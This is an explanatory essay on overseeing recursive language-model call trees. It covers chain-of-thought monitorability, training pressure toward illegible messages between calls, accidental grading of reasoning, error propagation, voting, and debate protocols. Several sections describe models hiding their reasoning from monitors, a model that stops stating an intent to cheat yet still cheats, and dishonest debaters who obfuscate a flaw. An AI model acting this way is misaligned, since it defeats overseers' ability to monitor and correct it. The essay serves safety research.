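Many researchers now study monitorability, a weaker requirement on a trace than faithfulness. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) adopts Guan and colleagues' definition of monitorability as how accurately a monitor can predict a chosen property of an agent's behavior. The property may be why the model gave an answer, which steps it took, or something about the output. For the contract run, the log is good evidence about the steps but much weaker evidence about why a leaf answered "yes".

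*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) points out that a trace can help a monitor even when it isn't a faithful explanation. If a leaf's reasoning mentions that the user seems sure about contract 217, a monitor has reason to check the leaf's answer, even if that remark didn't affect the answer.

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argue from the structure of transformers that reasoning should show up in text. A transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all leading language models, computes each token by passing information upward through a fixed number of layers. Information can get from a late layer back to an early one only if the model writes a token and then reads it. If a task has enough steps that depend on each other, the model therefore has to use its chain of thought as working memory. On easier tasks the model may still reason in writing,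 but it doesn't need to, and this tendency could disappear.

In a tree of calls, whatever the root finds out during a run can reach an ordinary leaf only through the leaf's prompt, and the leaf can pass back only its reply. Every message between them is therefore necessary in Korbak and colleagues' sense, however easy the task. But a necessary message may not be understandable. Korbak and colleagues note that a model could in principle use words with entirely different meanings, or write down only the harmless part of its reasoning. The 2026 paper on necessary reasoning states a similar conclusion in its title.

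### Training and the wording of messages

Messages between calls are readable today largely because models first learn from human text. Whether they stay readable depends on what later training rewards. In reinforcement learning that scores only the final answer, a message affects the score only by changing the chance that the answer is right. A clear English sentence and a private abbreviation earn the same reward if the receiving call responds to both in the same way. If the trainers also penalise length, the abbreviation earns more.

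Suppose a root and its leaves share one set of weights and train together on contract questions. At first a leaf returns "Yes, clause 14, but only if the supplier is insolvent". Over many rounds of training, this could shrink to "Y14i" and then to a string that no lawyer would connect with insolvency. The answers could improve throughout. Korbak and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which models trained only on outcomes drifted away from legible English, but their argument concerns single chains of thought, so applying it to messages between calls is an inference.

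Zhang and colleagues' training of Qwen3-8B and Harvey's training both changed only the root, which probably limits such drift. A root that needs useful replies from an unchanged leaf must write prompts that an ordinary model can process. This protection is limited because odd wording sometimes works on ordinary models too, and it is lost if a developer trains the root and leaf together.

Directly rewarding readable reasoning is risky. Korbak and colleagues warn that grading a chain of thought for style or inoffensive content can make it reflect the model's decisions less faithfully. A model penalised for writing that it intends to cheat might stop writing it and still cheat. Rewarding final answers that look good can also affect the reasoning indirectly. The same weights produce both, so the model can learn to make its reasoning look good too.

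Some developers have put this pressure on their models by accident. OpenAI reported in May 2026 that automated graders had read chains of thought while scoring some models in training, including GPT-5.4 mini. It found no clear reduction in monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. It still expects that enough such pressure would damage monitorability. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, by the outside AI safety group Redwood Research, mostly agrees with the analysis.

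Anthropic made a similar mistake. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error exposed about 8 percent of chains of thought to the reward function during the training of Claude Mythos, and the same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Exposure alone does not show how much the text affected the reward.

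Under OpenAI's guidelines of September 29, 2026, automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that models do not learn to evade monitoring (The Indian Express, *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*). The guidelines cover reinforcement learning, not the use of finished models.

It is unclear how such a rule should apply to a recursive system, because a leaf's reply is both the finished output of one call and a piece of intermediate reasoning for the whole run. If a developer treats the reply as output and grades it for tone or apparent care, the leaf may learn to sound more careful without reading any better. If the developer hides it from graders, nothing in the reward keeps it readable. Hiding the replies follows Korbak and colleagues' reasoning more closely, but developers would need to check regularly that people can still understand them.

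### How much control a model has over its text

The difference between reasoning and output also affects how far a monitor can trust what it reads. In a study published in March 2026, OpenAI and university researchers gave models instructions about their chains of thought, such as to reason through a genetics problem without using the word "chromosome". The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that success ranged from 0.1 percent for DeepSeek R1 to 36.1 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with most models below 10 percent. The same models followed such instructions in their final output 37.8 to 69.3 percent of the time.

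Low control over reasoning is good for monitoring, because a model that cannot reshape its reasoning on request probably can't disguise it either. But if an RLM is built on a closed model, nearly everything a reader can see in its log is output: the root's code and comments, its prompts to the leaves, and their replies. The study did not test recursive systems, but if its result carries over, the most visible parts of the call tree are also the parts a model can shape most easily.

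It also complicates the worry about training on outcomes, because more reinforcement learning with checkable answers reduced the models' control over their reasoning by more than a factor of ten. Less control makes it harder for a model to disguise its reasoning, but doesn't guarantee that the text stays legible. The pattern has not held for every later model, since Financial Express's *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* gives 60.9 percent for GPT-6 Astra in a test on chains of a different length. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) argues that the ability to evaluate leading models through their reasoning is weakening. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) states that the company evaluates monitorability during training and again before deployment.

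Developers can also train for readable reasoning without grading it. In *Behavior Cue Reasoning*, Cui, Killian and Ammanabrolu (2026) stopped two small models at each step of their reasoning and recorded the answer each would have given then. They inserted these working answers into the reasoning wherever the answer changed, then trained the models to reproduce the edited reasoning. The trained models stated each new working answer as they reasoned, and their scores on three kinds of task stayed the same or rose. Qwen3-8B's score rose from 62.5 to 69.2 percent on problems from a 2025 mathematics competition.

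The markers also revealed reasoning that had no effect on the answer. On the competition problems, Qwen3-8B never changed its answer when Cui and colleagues forced it to continue past the point where it was about to stop. In a trace, the text written after that point could still look like careful checking.

These were single chains of thought, but a root could report its working answer in the same way after each turn. If the answer changed from eleven contracts to twelve just after the root read the reply about 217, a reader would have reason to test that reply first. In the run with the 131 users, a reader could have used such reports, if they were accurate, to find the turn at which the root's working answer stopped matching the stored list.

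## How do mistakes enter and spread through a tree of calls?

A recursive run can return a wrong answer because of a mistake in how the root splits the task, in the context a sub-call receives, in a leaf's answer, in how the answers are combined, or in the decision to stop.

| Where the error enters | Example in the contract run |
|---|---|
| Split | The root's loop covers 290 contracts instead of 300 |
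| Context | A leaf receives an amendment without the contract it amends |
| Leaf answer | A leaf misreads clause 14 and replies "yes" |
| Combination | The root's code counts a contract twice |
| Stopping | The root returns its list after half the batches |

The published instructions for GPT-5 contain a missing-context error. In one of Zhang and colleagues' worked examples, code goes through a book section by section and stores each sub-call's reply in a variable called `buffer`. The prompt for the last section instead inserts `buffers`, which the example never defines. If a root copied this code exactly, Python would stop with an error at the last section, and the root could correct the name. But if an earlier turn had created a variable called `buffers`, the code would run and the last call would receive whatever that variable held.

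Errors in combining replies can be just as small. In one published run, the code asks a sub-call to label a batch of trivia questions, one category per line, and splits the reply at the line breaks. Suppose a reply to 30 questions leaves out the fourth label. If the code only counts categories, one count is too low by one, but if it matches labels to questions by position, 26 questions get the label meant for the next question.

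How far an error spreads depends on what the root does with the answers. If the root is making a list, one wrong leaf adds or removes one contract. If the company asks whether any contract allows termination without notice, and none does, a single false "yes" makes the whole answer wrong. With 300 leaves that each have a 1 percent chance of a false "yes", the whole answer is wrong 95 percent of the time. If the company asks whether most contracts allow it, the root will almost always be right with the same leaves.

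### When a failed call looks like an answer

Zhang and colleagues blame syntax errors for Qwen3-Coder's lower scores at greater depth. These errors have more places to occur as the tree grows. In the contract run, only the root writes code at depth 1, but at depth 2 the 30 batch calls write code too. If each call that writes code had a 5 percent chance of failing permanently (an invented figure), the chance of at least one failure would rise from 5 to 80 percent.

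A model can recover from a syntax error because Python reports the error and the model can try again. Qwen3-Coder made many more syntax errors than GPT-5, even in runs that ended with the right answer.

The damage is worse when a sub-call fails and its parent treats the result as an answer. The contract code from earlier adds a contract to the list only if the reply begins with "yes", so an error message, an empty reply or one that breaks off early counts as "no". Zhang and colleagues saw replies break off early in several runs with another Qwen model, which used up its output limit on reasoning. If a batch call fails at depth 2, ten contracts drop out, and the final list looks the same as if none of the ten had qualified. A root can prevent this by accepting only replies that begin with "yes" or "no" and asking again after anything else.

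### Three failures in the reproduction

Wang's reproduction, in which accuracy mostly fell as depth increased, includes raw output from three failed runs.

In the strangest case, DeepSeek v3.2, running at depth 2, was searching a long text for a hidden number. The question was "What are all the special magic numbers for unknown mentioned in the provided text?" After 260 seconds the run returned 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126. These are the magic numbers of nuclear physics, the counts of protons or neutrons that make an atomic nucleus especially stable. They had nothing to do with the hidden number.

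Wang concludes that deep recursion made the model stop using its input and answer from training. A more specific explanation is that some call received the question without the text. The sub-calls' prompts would settle this, but Wang does not print them. The question also looks damaged, since "unknown" probably stands where the item's name should be. A model could still work out what the question meant from the whole text, but a sub-call that lacked the text would have to guess.

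The second failure happened at the handover to the user. Kimi K2 spent 20 minutes counting abbreviations at depth 1, then returned Python code to set the count to 5 and print it. Earlier, all of Kimi's recursive runs had failed because the RLM package could not process the special markers around its reasoning, until Wang added code to remove the markers.

In the third, DeepSeek had to identify which of two categories was more common. It took 741.5 seconds at depth 2 and returned a long derivation instead of the short answer the question required. The run used only 11,715 tokens, and Wang attributes the delay to sub-calls that ran one after another to verify answers the model already had.

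DeepSeek without any scaffold also wrote long explanations where the benchmark required a short answer, although Wang presents these failures as unique to the RLM framework. The samples were small, so the examples show what can go wrong but not how often.

### Deciding when to stop

A root can stop too early, as when a model submits its plan as the final answer, or too late, as when Qwen3-Coder rebuilt a finished list five times. The usual remedy is a fixed limit. *State Representation and Termination for Recursive Reasoning Systems* argues that every common limit fails predictably. A maximum number of steps is too high for easy tasks and too low for hard ones. A token budget accounts for how many tokens more work would use, but not for whether that work would help. A model's stated confidence is least reliable on the hardest tasks.

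The paper proposes stopping when the order of two operations no longer matters. One operation, $P_e$, adds a new piece of evidence $e$ to the system's notes $\theta$. The other, $Q$, tidies the notes by merging duplicates and dropping the weaker of two conflicting claims. The order-gap is the distance between the two results:

$$\Omega(\theta; e) = \lVert Q(P_e(\theta)) - P_e(Q(\theta)) \rVert.$$

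Suppose the notes on contract 217 contain a strong "yes" and a weak "no", and the next document is an amendment that supports the "no". If the system tidies the notes first, it deletes the "no" before the amendment arrives. If it adds the amendment first, the "no" may outweigh the "yes". The gap between the two results is large, so the system should continue. It can stop once new documents make no difference in either order.

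This is a mathematical proposal, which the paper illustrates with a two-dimensional example. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, the gap is informative near a settled state, but it says that a small gap does not guarantee a correct answer. For example, a root that has settled on a wrong reading of clause 14 would also have a small gap.

### Three hundred answers at 99 percent

Even if the root splits, combines and stops correctly, the leaves will make mistakes. Suppose each leaf judges its contract correctly 99 percent of the time and the errors are independent, so one error doesn't change the chance of another. Across 300 contracts, the run then makes three errors on average, and the probability that the whole list is right is $0.99^{300}$, or about 5 percent.

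It also matters whether the leaves wrongly list contracts or miss them. Suppose twelve contracts qualify, and the leaves err at the same rate on qualifying and non-qualifying contracts. A run will wrongly list about three of the other 288, but only about one run in nine will miss any of the twelve. A lawyer who reads the 15 or so listed contracts (about three hours' work) and strikes out the wrong ones will have a perfect list 89 percent of the time. This works only if the leaves don't miss qualifying contracts at a higher rate than they wrongly list others.

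A run can also ask about each contract three times and take the majority. The majority is right with probability

$$0.99^3 + 3 \times 0.99^2 \times 0.01 = 0.9997,$$

and the whole list is right about 91 percent of the time. The third call is only necessary when the first two disagree, so this takes about 606 calls instead of 900.

A slightly different rule does better for almost the same price. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, keep sampling answers until one is $k$ votes ahead of every other. If the right answer has probability $p$ and a single wrong answer has the rest, the right one wins with probability

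$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}.$$

The chance that all $s$ steps of a task come out right is this quantity raised to the power $s$. The table applies the formula to the contracts and to a task of about a million steps at 99.9 percent accuracy per step.

| Lead required | Calls for 300 contracts | All 300 right | All of a million steps right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 300 | 5% | Practically 0% |
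| 2 | 612 | 97% | 35% |
| 3 | 918 | 99.97% | 99.9% |

The lead needed for a given reliability grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, $s$, because each extra vote of lead divides the error rate by a constant factor. The total number of votes therefore grows in proportion to $s \ln s$, only a little faster than the number of steps.

Voting stays cheap only when each call handles few steps. Meyerson and colleagues compare complete answers, so a call that handles $m$ steps must get all of them right to cast a correct vote. Under their formula, this multiplies the cost by about $1/p^{m-1}$ relative to one step per call, where $p$ is the accuracy on each step. At 99 percent accuracy, ten steps per call add about 9 percent to the cost, but a thousand multiply it by about 23,000.

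### Why copies of one model are not independent

All of these figures assume that errors are independent, but errors from three calls to one model are not. The calls share the same weights and usually the same prompt, and random sampling varies the wording of an answer more than the tendencies behind it. If contract 217 has a misleading heading, all three calls may be misled by it.

Majority voting loses most of its benefit if the errors are even partly dependent. Suppose half of the 1 percent error rate comes from contracts that the model misreads every time, and the other half is random. A majority vote of three nearly eliminates the random errors but leaves all the others. The whole list is then right about 22 percent of the time, instead of the 91 percent expected if all errors were independent.

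Voting can also make errors more likely. If the model reads an ambiguous clause correctly only 40 percent of the time, requiring a lead of three votes lowers the chance of a correct result to 23 percent. The extra votes would make the wrong answer look well supported.

Before their main experiment, Meyerson and colleagues tested whether errors were independent. They asked GPT-4.1 mini about the same 10,000 randomly chosen steps twice, and no step was wrong both times. That is a good sign for typical steps, but a sample of 10,000 will usually miss a problem that affects one step in 100,000, and a million-step run would contain about ten such steps. In the full run, under the loosest settings, far more steps were wrong in both of the first two votes than the one or two expected if errors were independent. One step needed 18 rounds of voting, and a few others had unusually high error rates for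 no apparent reason.

Calls that differ more should share fewer errors. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt for each vote or using different models, but they used neither method in the main experiment. Neither would help if every prompt left out the amendment that changes clause 14.

### A million steps without an error

The main experiment used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With $D$ disks, the shortest solution takes $2^D - 1$ moves, or 1,048,575 for 20 disks. Earlier work found that leading models working alone usually succeeded with up to five or six disks and almost always failed with more.

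Meyerson and colleagues used a separate call for each move. The prompt contained a strategy for the puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The call returned the next move and the new position, which went into the next prompt. A single uncorrected error would therefore make every later call work from a wrong position. To be accepted, an answer needed a lead of three votes.

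They also had the system discard any reply that ran past 750 tokens or broke the required format, and ask again before the vote. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10 percent of the time, compared with about 0.1 percent for shorter ones. Discarding badly formatted replies also left fewer steps with two wrong votes than repairing the format did. The researchers' explanation is that a formatting error often indicates confused reasoning. Discarding a reply loses little work when it covers one move, but it would be much harder to justify for Kimi's 20-minute count, where the returned code already contained the answer.

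The system completed the puzzle without an error, using a small model that does no extended reasoning. This is strong evidence that voting on small steps can stop errors from accumulating. The evidence comes from one run of one puzzle, although the same votes would also have produced a perfect solution under a simpler rule, where the first answer to get three votes wins.

The puzzle is an unusually favourable case because the researchers knew the decomposition in advance. Each call needed only a short description of the position, and the same strategy applied at every step. Correct answers to the same step were always identical, so a program could count votes by exact match. The researchers could also calculate the right answer to any step, which let them measure the error rate on a sample and choose the model and the required vote lead before paying for the full run.

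A root with 300 contracts has none of these guarantees. It has to decide whether an amendment belongs with its contract, and voting among the leaves cannot correct that decision. If all three leaves read the contract without its amendment, they can agree on an answer that the amendment makes false. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They distinguish execution, which they tested, from insight, which includes working out a plan, and leave insight mostly to future work. In their preliminary experiments on multiplying large numbers, models proposed ways to split the problem and other calls voted on the proposals. They describe the results as promising.

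### Checking an answer before another call uses it

LongCoT-mini resembles the Hanoi experiment more than the contracts, because later sub-problems depend on earlier answers. If each answer is right 99 percent of the time, all 20 answers in a chain will be right about 82 percent of the time. In the hints they gave GPT-5.2 for these problems, Zhang and colleagues therefore instruct the root to verify each answer before another call uses it.

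Besides rewording the question and sending it again, the root can check whether the answer is plausible, for example whether it has the right sign and units or falls in the expected range. If the answer fails this check, the root repeats only that sub-problem and adds the reason for the failure to the prompt.

For a yes-or-no question, asking in pairs until both replies agree is the same as requiring a lead of two votes. If the errors were independent, this method would get all 300 contract answers right 97 percent of the time. Rewording the question may reduce shared errors. A plausibility check can catch an error that both replies share, but it would not catch a wrong "yes" about contract 217, because "yes" is always a plausible answer.

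The sample code in the hints does not follow the hints' own rule. It stores each reply as soon as it arrives and makes it available to the next sub-problems. The prompts for those sub-problems then label the stored values "Verified parent values (use EXACTLY, do not recompute)". A root that copied the loop without adding a check would pass an untested answer to the next call, labelled as verified and with an instruction not to recompute it.

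The RLM scored higher with the hints, but Zhang and colleagues tested the hints only together. The gain could come from better splitting, the warning against brute force, or the checks. A run with the same hints but without the checks would help separate these effects.

### Finding the step that caused a failure

In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) measured how well people and models can find where a failed run went wrong. They are a different team from the one behind the RLM. They collected 184 failed runs from 127 systems in which several language model agents take turns on a task, such as answering a question that requires web research. Software had assembled 126 of the systems, and their runs had at most ten steps. The other, Magentic-One, was designed by hand with five specialised agents, and its runs had up to 130 steps.

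The researchers looked for the decisive error in each run, which they define as the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. Three experts read the logs, marked the responsible agent and step, and discussed uncertain cases until they agreed. This took them 84 hours in total, or about 27 minutes per failure. They were unsure about 15 to 30 percent of their initial judgements.

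GPT-4o then tried to find the same errors in three ways: it read the whole log at once, went through the log step by step until it found an error, or repeatedly picked which half of the remaining log contained the error. The table gives the percentage it got right when it was not given the correct answer to the original task.

| Method | Agent, automatic systems | Agent, Magentic-One | Step, automatic systems | Step, Magentic-One |
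|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1 | 12.0 | 19.1 | 4.2 |
| Whole log at once | 51.1 | 53.4 | 13.5 | 3.5 |
| Step by step | 26.0 | 32.8 | 15.3 | 8.8 |
| Repeated halving | 30.1 | 36.2 | 16.6 | 6.9 |

GPT-4o was much better at identifying the agent that made the decisive error than the step where it occurred. On the automatically built systems, all three methods found the step less often than random guessing would. The best step result on Magentic-One was 8.8 percent, or about five of its 58 logs. Even the agent scores may overstate the model's ability, because the web browser agent made more of the decisive errors than any other agent, and the table doesn't include a method that always blames it for comparison.

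Supplying the correct answer to the task helped on the short logs, where the step-by-step method found the exact step 25.5 percent of the time. On the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, every method's accuracy fell to nearly zero. Finding a rough location was easier, and GPT-4o came within five steps of the error in 43 percent of the Magentic-One runs when it read the whole log at once. Using one method to name the agent and another to search only that agent's steps found the exact step 12.3 percent of the time, but used 70 percent more tokens than the step-by-step search alone.

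OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, reached 13.8 percent on the Magentic-One steps, and DeepSeek R1 reached 6.9 percent. All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones may do much better. The test also depends on human judgement about how a different step would have changed the outcome. Replacing the step and rerunning the rest, as in the tests of sub-answers described earlier, would check that judgement directly.

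A call tree makes some of these searches easier than a log of agents taking turns. In the depth-2 run, if a lawyer finds that contract 217 should not be on the list, the mistake can only have come from the root, one batch call or one leaf. But if the company knows only that the total is wrong, the mistake could be in any of the 331 calls.

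## Can people supervise a large task by checking its parts?

A lawyer who can't read 300 contracts can still judge whether one clause allows termination without notice. Years before RLMs existed, AI safety researchers asked whether many small judgements like this could let people vouch for work too large to judge as a whole. The research organisation Ought (2020) studied this idea as factored cognition, which means breaking intellectual work into small pieces that are easier to check and automate. Much of the interest came from a problem in training, where models learn partly from people's judgements of their work, but those judgements are unreliable on tasks people can't evaluate.

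### Copies, imitations and assistants

In 2016 Paul Christiano described an idealised form of the idea in *Humans Consulting HCH*. (HCH is a recursive acronym for the title.) A person answers questions with the help of a machine, which answers every question exactly as that person would if they could consult the same machine. Suppose the person is a lawyer with one hour per question. If asked about the 300 contracts, she could divide them among imitations of herself, each of which would have its own hour and could consult further imitations.

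This tree can have the same shape as the depth-2 contract run, but every node uses the lawyer's judgement, and nobody checks the tree from outside. Its appeal is that she would endorse each step, including how the question was split, because she would have done the same herself. Supporters hope that enough short stretches of thinking can replace one very long one, so that a vast team of copies of a business owner could draft a contract as well as an expert lawyer. No one has shown this. Christiano considered HCH the best precise model he had of a person's "enlightened judgment", but also called it "pretty problematic".

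A training method called iterated amplification tries to approximate such a tree with a real model. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, describe it as building up a training signal for hard problems from solutions to easier ones. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) gives a compact definition of one version. Let $\mathrm{Amp}(M)$ be the procedure in which a person answers a question with access to model $M$. Each new model learns to imitate what the person produced with the help of the previous one:

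$$M_{n+1} \approx \mathrm{Amp}(M_n).$$

If the person asks ten sub-questions each time, $M_1$ learns to do in one call what took ten calls to $M_0$. $M_2$ learns to do the work of 100 calls to $M_0$, and $M_3$ the work of 1,000. The person never handles more than ten answers at once. If the imitation were perfect and the model eventually stopped changing, $M$ would equal $\mathrm{Amp}(M)$, which is the definition of HCH. In practice, imitation is imperfect, and an error in $M_1$ enters the training data for $M_2$. Christiano and colleagues tested the method only on algorithmic tasks.

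In recursive reward modelling, people judge answers instead of producing them, and agents that have already been trained help them evaluate the next one. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) bases this on ordinary reward modelling, in which one model learns from a user's feedback what the user wants and a second is trained to score well by that standard. According to the survey *AI Alignment* (2023), the first agent learns from human feedback alone, and each later agent takes on a harder task with feedback from the level below. The lawyer might first train an agent to find termination clauses, which she can check herself. She could then use it to judge a second agent's report on all 300 contracts, though her judgment would depend on the accuracy of the first agent's searches.

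### Judging one step without the rest

Ought tested the idea with human participants, using film reviews by Roger Ebert. An expert read a whole review and made a claim about it that was at least 90 percent likely to be true or at least 90 percent likely to be false. The expert then wrote subclaims to support the claim, even if it was false, and backed each subclaim with quotes. A second expert added quotes that undermined the argument. Other participants each judged a single step, such as whether some quotes supported a subclaim, without seeing the other steps. The method accepted the original claim only if every step passed.

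The analysis covers 49 arguments, with 1,552 judgements of the deepest version of each. Ought also tried two shallower versions.

| What the judges had | True claims accepted | Accepted claims that were true | All claims classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 8% | 100% | 55% |
| The claim and quotes | 36% | 82% | 65% |
| The claim, subclaims and quotes | 42% | 91% | 69% |

The 100 percent in the first row is based on two accepted claims. Rejecting every claim would have been correct about half the time, so 69 percent is some improvement. The difference between the last two rows is too small to show that deeper trees helped.

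These figures are also the best case, because Ought chose its rule for accepting or rejecting a step after the experiment, separately for each row. The rule set how to combine the judges' opinions of a step and how confident they had to be. For the deepest trees, it rejected a step if roughly the most sceptical judge rated it below 23 percent. Under two other plausible rules, accuracy fell to 59 and 55 percent. Judges often disagreed widely about the same step, and on average they leaned towards believing even the false claims.

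The mistakes are more informative than the totals. One false claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotes called the characters "rich kids" and "slumming brats", but the reviewer was describing immature adults. Someone who had read the whole review would have known this, partly because it mentions that one character is a college graduate. The second expert struggled to find a short quote showing that the characters were adults.

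In another case, the claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world. The subclaims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was glad it was spreading, but not that the reviewer was glad because of its politics. In fact, the reviewer admired the film's artistic treatment of history. Judges missed the gap, and the second expert could not point it out because the rules allowed only quotes, and no quote could show that evidence was missing. Ought found that overlooked gaps contributed to eight of the nine false claims that passed under the rule it used for this part of the analysis.

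### Summarising whole books

A year later, OpenAI researchers applied the idea, previously tested with people, to model training. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to summarise novels far longer than its window of 2,048 tokens. A fixed program cut each book into about 200 passages of around 600 tokens. The model summarised each passage, then groups of those summaries, and so on until it had one summary of the book. Where space allowed, it also received earlier summaries from the same level, which gave it background for passages from the middle of a book.

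People wrote example summaries and compared pairs of summaries written by the model. They judged each summary only against the text the model had received for that step. For a step high in the tree, that text was a set of the model's lower-level summaries, not the original pages.

Splitting the task saved the human judges a lot of time. Reading a full book took over 12 hours on average, and writing a summary took more than another hour. Together, these took over 50 times as long as one of the small tasks. The tree also let people trace an isolated fact in the final summary back to a page. Training on only the first 10 to 13 passages of each book and the step that combined them worked about as well as training on the whole tree, so the skill carried over without people supervising every level.

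Wu and colleagues tested their models on 40 popular books published in 2020, too recent to be in GPT-3's training data. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the models' summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. Just over 5 percent of the best model's summaries received a 6, and more than 15 percent received a 5. On average, that model's summaries were much worse than the human ones, and they often read like lists of events.

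GPT-3 is far behind current models, so those ratings are now mostly of historical interest, but one comparison within the study is still relevant. Raters scored the whole-book summaries significantly lower than any of the separate steps, so people who judged the steps one at a time would have thought too highly of the result.

Part of the reason is that the judges could only check each step against its own input. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for a character's hand. He is asking for a dance, but this is clear only from the rest of the chapter, and the model wrote that he asked for "her hand in marriage". A judge who saw only that passage could approve this summary, and a judge one level up would then receive the marriage proposal as fact.

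Omissions can build up in the same way. With 200 passages of 600 tokens and a final limit of 384 tokens, the final summary is at most about 1/300 the length of the original text. A clue in a detective story may look too minor to mention until the last chapter explains it. Any summary may reasonably omit the clue, and someone who works only from the summaries above that one can't tell that it existed.

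Human judgements became less reliable at higher levels of summarization. Wu and colleagues found that people agreed less often about which summary was better when the summaries they worked from were less coherent. They suggest letting judges consult the original text when an input is confusing or contradictory, but did not try this because the models could not read enough text at once and the judges' task would have been harder.

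### An argument whose flaw nobody can find

Even a person who can always tell whether a step is right will miss an error in a step they don't check. If one of the 331 calls in the contract run contains the decisive error, a person who checks 30 calls at random will find it only 9 percent of the time.

Debate is a proposal for finding the step that a person should check. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei suggested that two models should argue about an answer. One defends the answer, and the other, the critic, chooses which part to attack. The defender breaks that part into smaller claims and the critic chooses again, until a claim is small enough for a person to check and judge. A person could then supervise a very large argument by following a single path through it, as long as the critic knows where the flaw is.

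*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes experiments in which people debated physics questions in front of judges who knew less physics. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that even an equally expert opponent could not locate. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, this was possible for every physics question they studied.

Suppose both debaters know that contract 217 does not allow termination without notice. The dishonest one argues that it does and makes two claims:

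1. The 2019 amendment is in force.
2. If the amendment is in force, the contract allows termination without notice.

The second claim is false if the amendment is in force, and the first is false if it isn't. (Logicians count an "if" statement as true when its condition is false.) So exactly one claim is false, but if neither debater knows whether the amendment took effect, they can't tell which. The honest debater can only say that one of the claims must be false.

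The dishonest debater can then do the same to each claim. Here $F$ is the false conclusion, $A$ is the claim about the amendment, $B$ and $C$ are two more statements that are each about 50 percent likely to be true, and the arrow means "if the first, then the second". The debater defends $A$ with "$B \Rightarrow A$" and "$(B \Rightarrow A) \Rightarrow A$", and defends "$A \Rightarrow F$" with the two claims that contain $C$ in the table.

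| The facts | The only false claim |
|---|---|
| $A$ is true and $C$ is true | $C \Rightarrow (A \Rightarrow F)$ |
| $A$ is true and $C$ is false | $(C \Rightarrow (A \Rightarrow F)) \Rightarrow (A \Rightarrow F)$ |
| $A$ is false and $B$ is true | $B \Rightarrow A$ |
| $A$ is false and $B$ is false | $(B \Rightarrow A) \Rightarrow A$ |

Each of the four claims is 75 percent likely to be true. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims and one is false, so a judge who checks 50 of them will miss it 95 percent of the time.

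Formal logic like this looks suspicious, but Barnes and Christiano found nothing that would let a judge reliably tell their obfuscated physics arguments from honest ones. Honest arguments were also long, and a single error could undermine them. Two honest argument trees that they show have more than 20 claims each, even with most of the argument missing. Whether the argument is honest or obfuscated, one debater tells the judge that it is probably sound, the other says that there is probably a mistake somewhere, and whatever the judge checks will almost always be correct.

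They conclude that people can trust a large argument if it is either small enough for random checks to find a single flaw or robust enough that only many flaws would make it wrong.

A reply below the post extends the problem to iterated amplification, where no debater is trying to deceive anyone. A person or model may split a question into parts, some of which the model cannot answer. The resulting tree can look the same as one with a good split and a right answer, and telling them apart may require expanding the whole tree.

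### A critic who only gives probabilities

The best-developed reply does not require the critic to find the flaw. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) uses two models, a prover and an estimator. The prover answers the question and splits its argument into subclaims. The estimator estimates how likely each combination of subclaims is to be true. The prover then picks a subclaim and marks the estimator's probability for it as too high or too low. It splits that subclaim further, and the process repeats until a person judges the last one.

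In each round after the opening, Alice's reward is proportional to

$$s\,(v - \hat{p}),$$

where $\hat{p}$ is Bob's probability for the claim under discussion and $s$ is 1 if Alice says it is too low, $-1$ if she says it is too high, and 0 if she accepts it. In the last round, $v$ is the person's verdict, 1 for true and 0 for false. In earlier rounds, $v$ comes from Bob's own probabilities for the next set of subclaims, which catches him if his estimates don't fit together. Bob loses whatever Alice gains.

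The four claims about contract 217 show why obfuscation stops paying. Bob doesn't know which one is false, so he gives each a probability of 75 percent and says that exactly one is wrong. This makes Alice's conclusion false on his account. Suppose Alice picks a claim and says that 75 percent is too low. If she doesn't know where the flaw is either, her claim is true three times in four and earns 0.25, and false one time in four and costs her 0.75. On average she gains

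$$0.75 \times 0.25 - 0.25 \times 0.75 = 0.$$

The same strategy also works against honest provers. Suppose Alice presents a correct proof with ten steps, all of them necessary. Bob can dishonestly say that each step is 90 percent likely to be right and that exactly one is wrong. He is completely wrong about the proof but only ten percentage points off on each step, so Alice can earn only 0.1 by exposing him.

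Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore need the argument to be stable. Suppose each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$. The argument is $\rho$-stable if the chance that these errors change its conclusion is at most $\rho\varepsilon$, however the errors are correlated. An argument with ten necessary steps has $\rho = 10$. They compare this with a claim about a majority. If two thirds of all studies find that a drug works, the claim that most studies find this has $\rho = 4$, however many studies there are.

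Their theorem shows that an honest Alice can secure an average reward of at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ in a debate with $d$ levels if her argument is stable and she can answer every subclaim correctly. It also shows that for any dishonest Alice, some Bob can keep her average reward low, even when her argument is unstable and nobody can answer its subclaims. The protocol will therefore reject some true answers, but its protection against false ones doesn't depend on stability.

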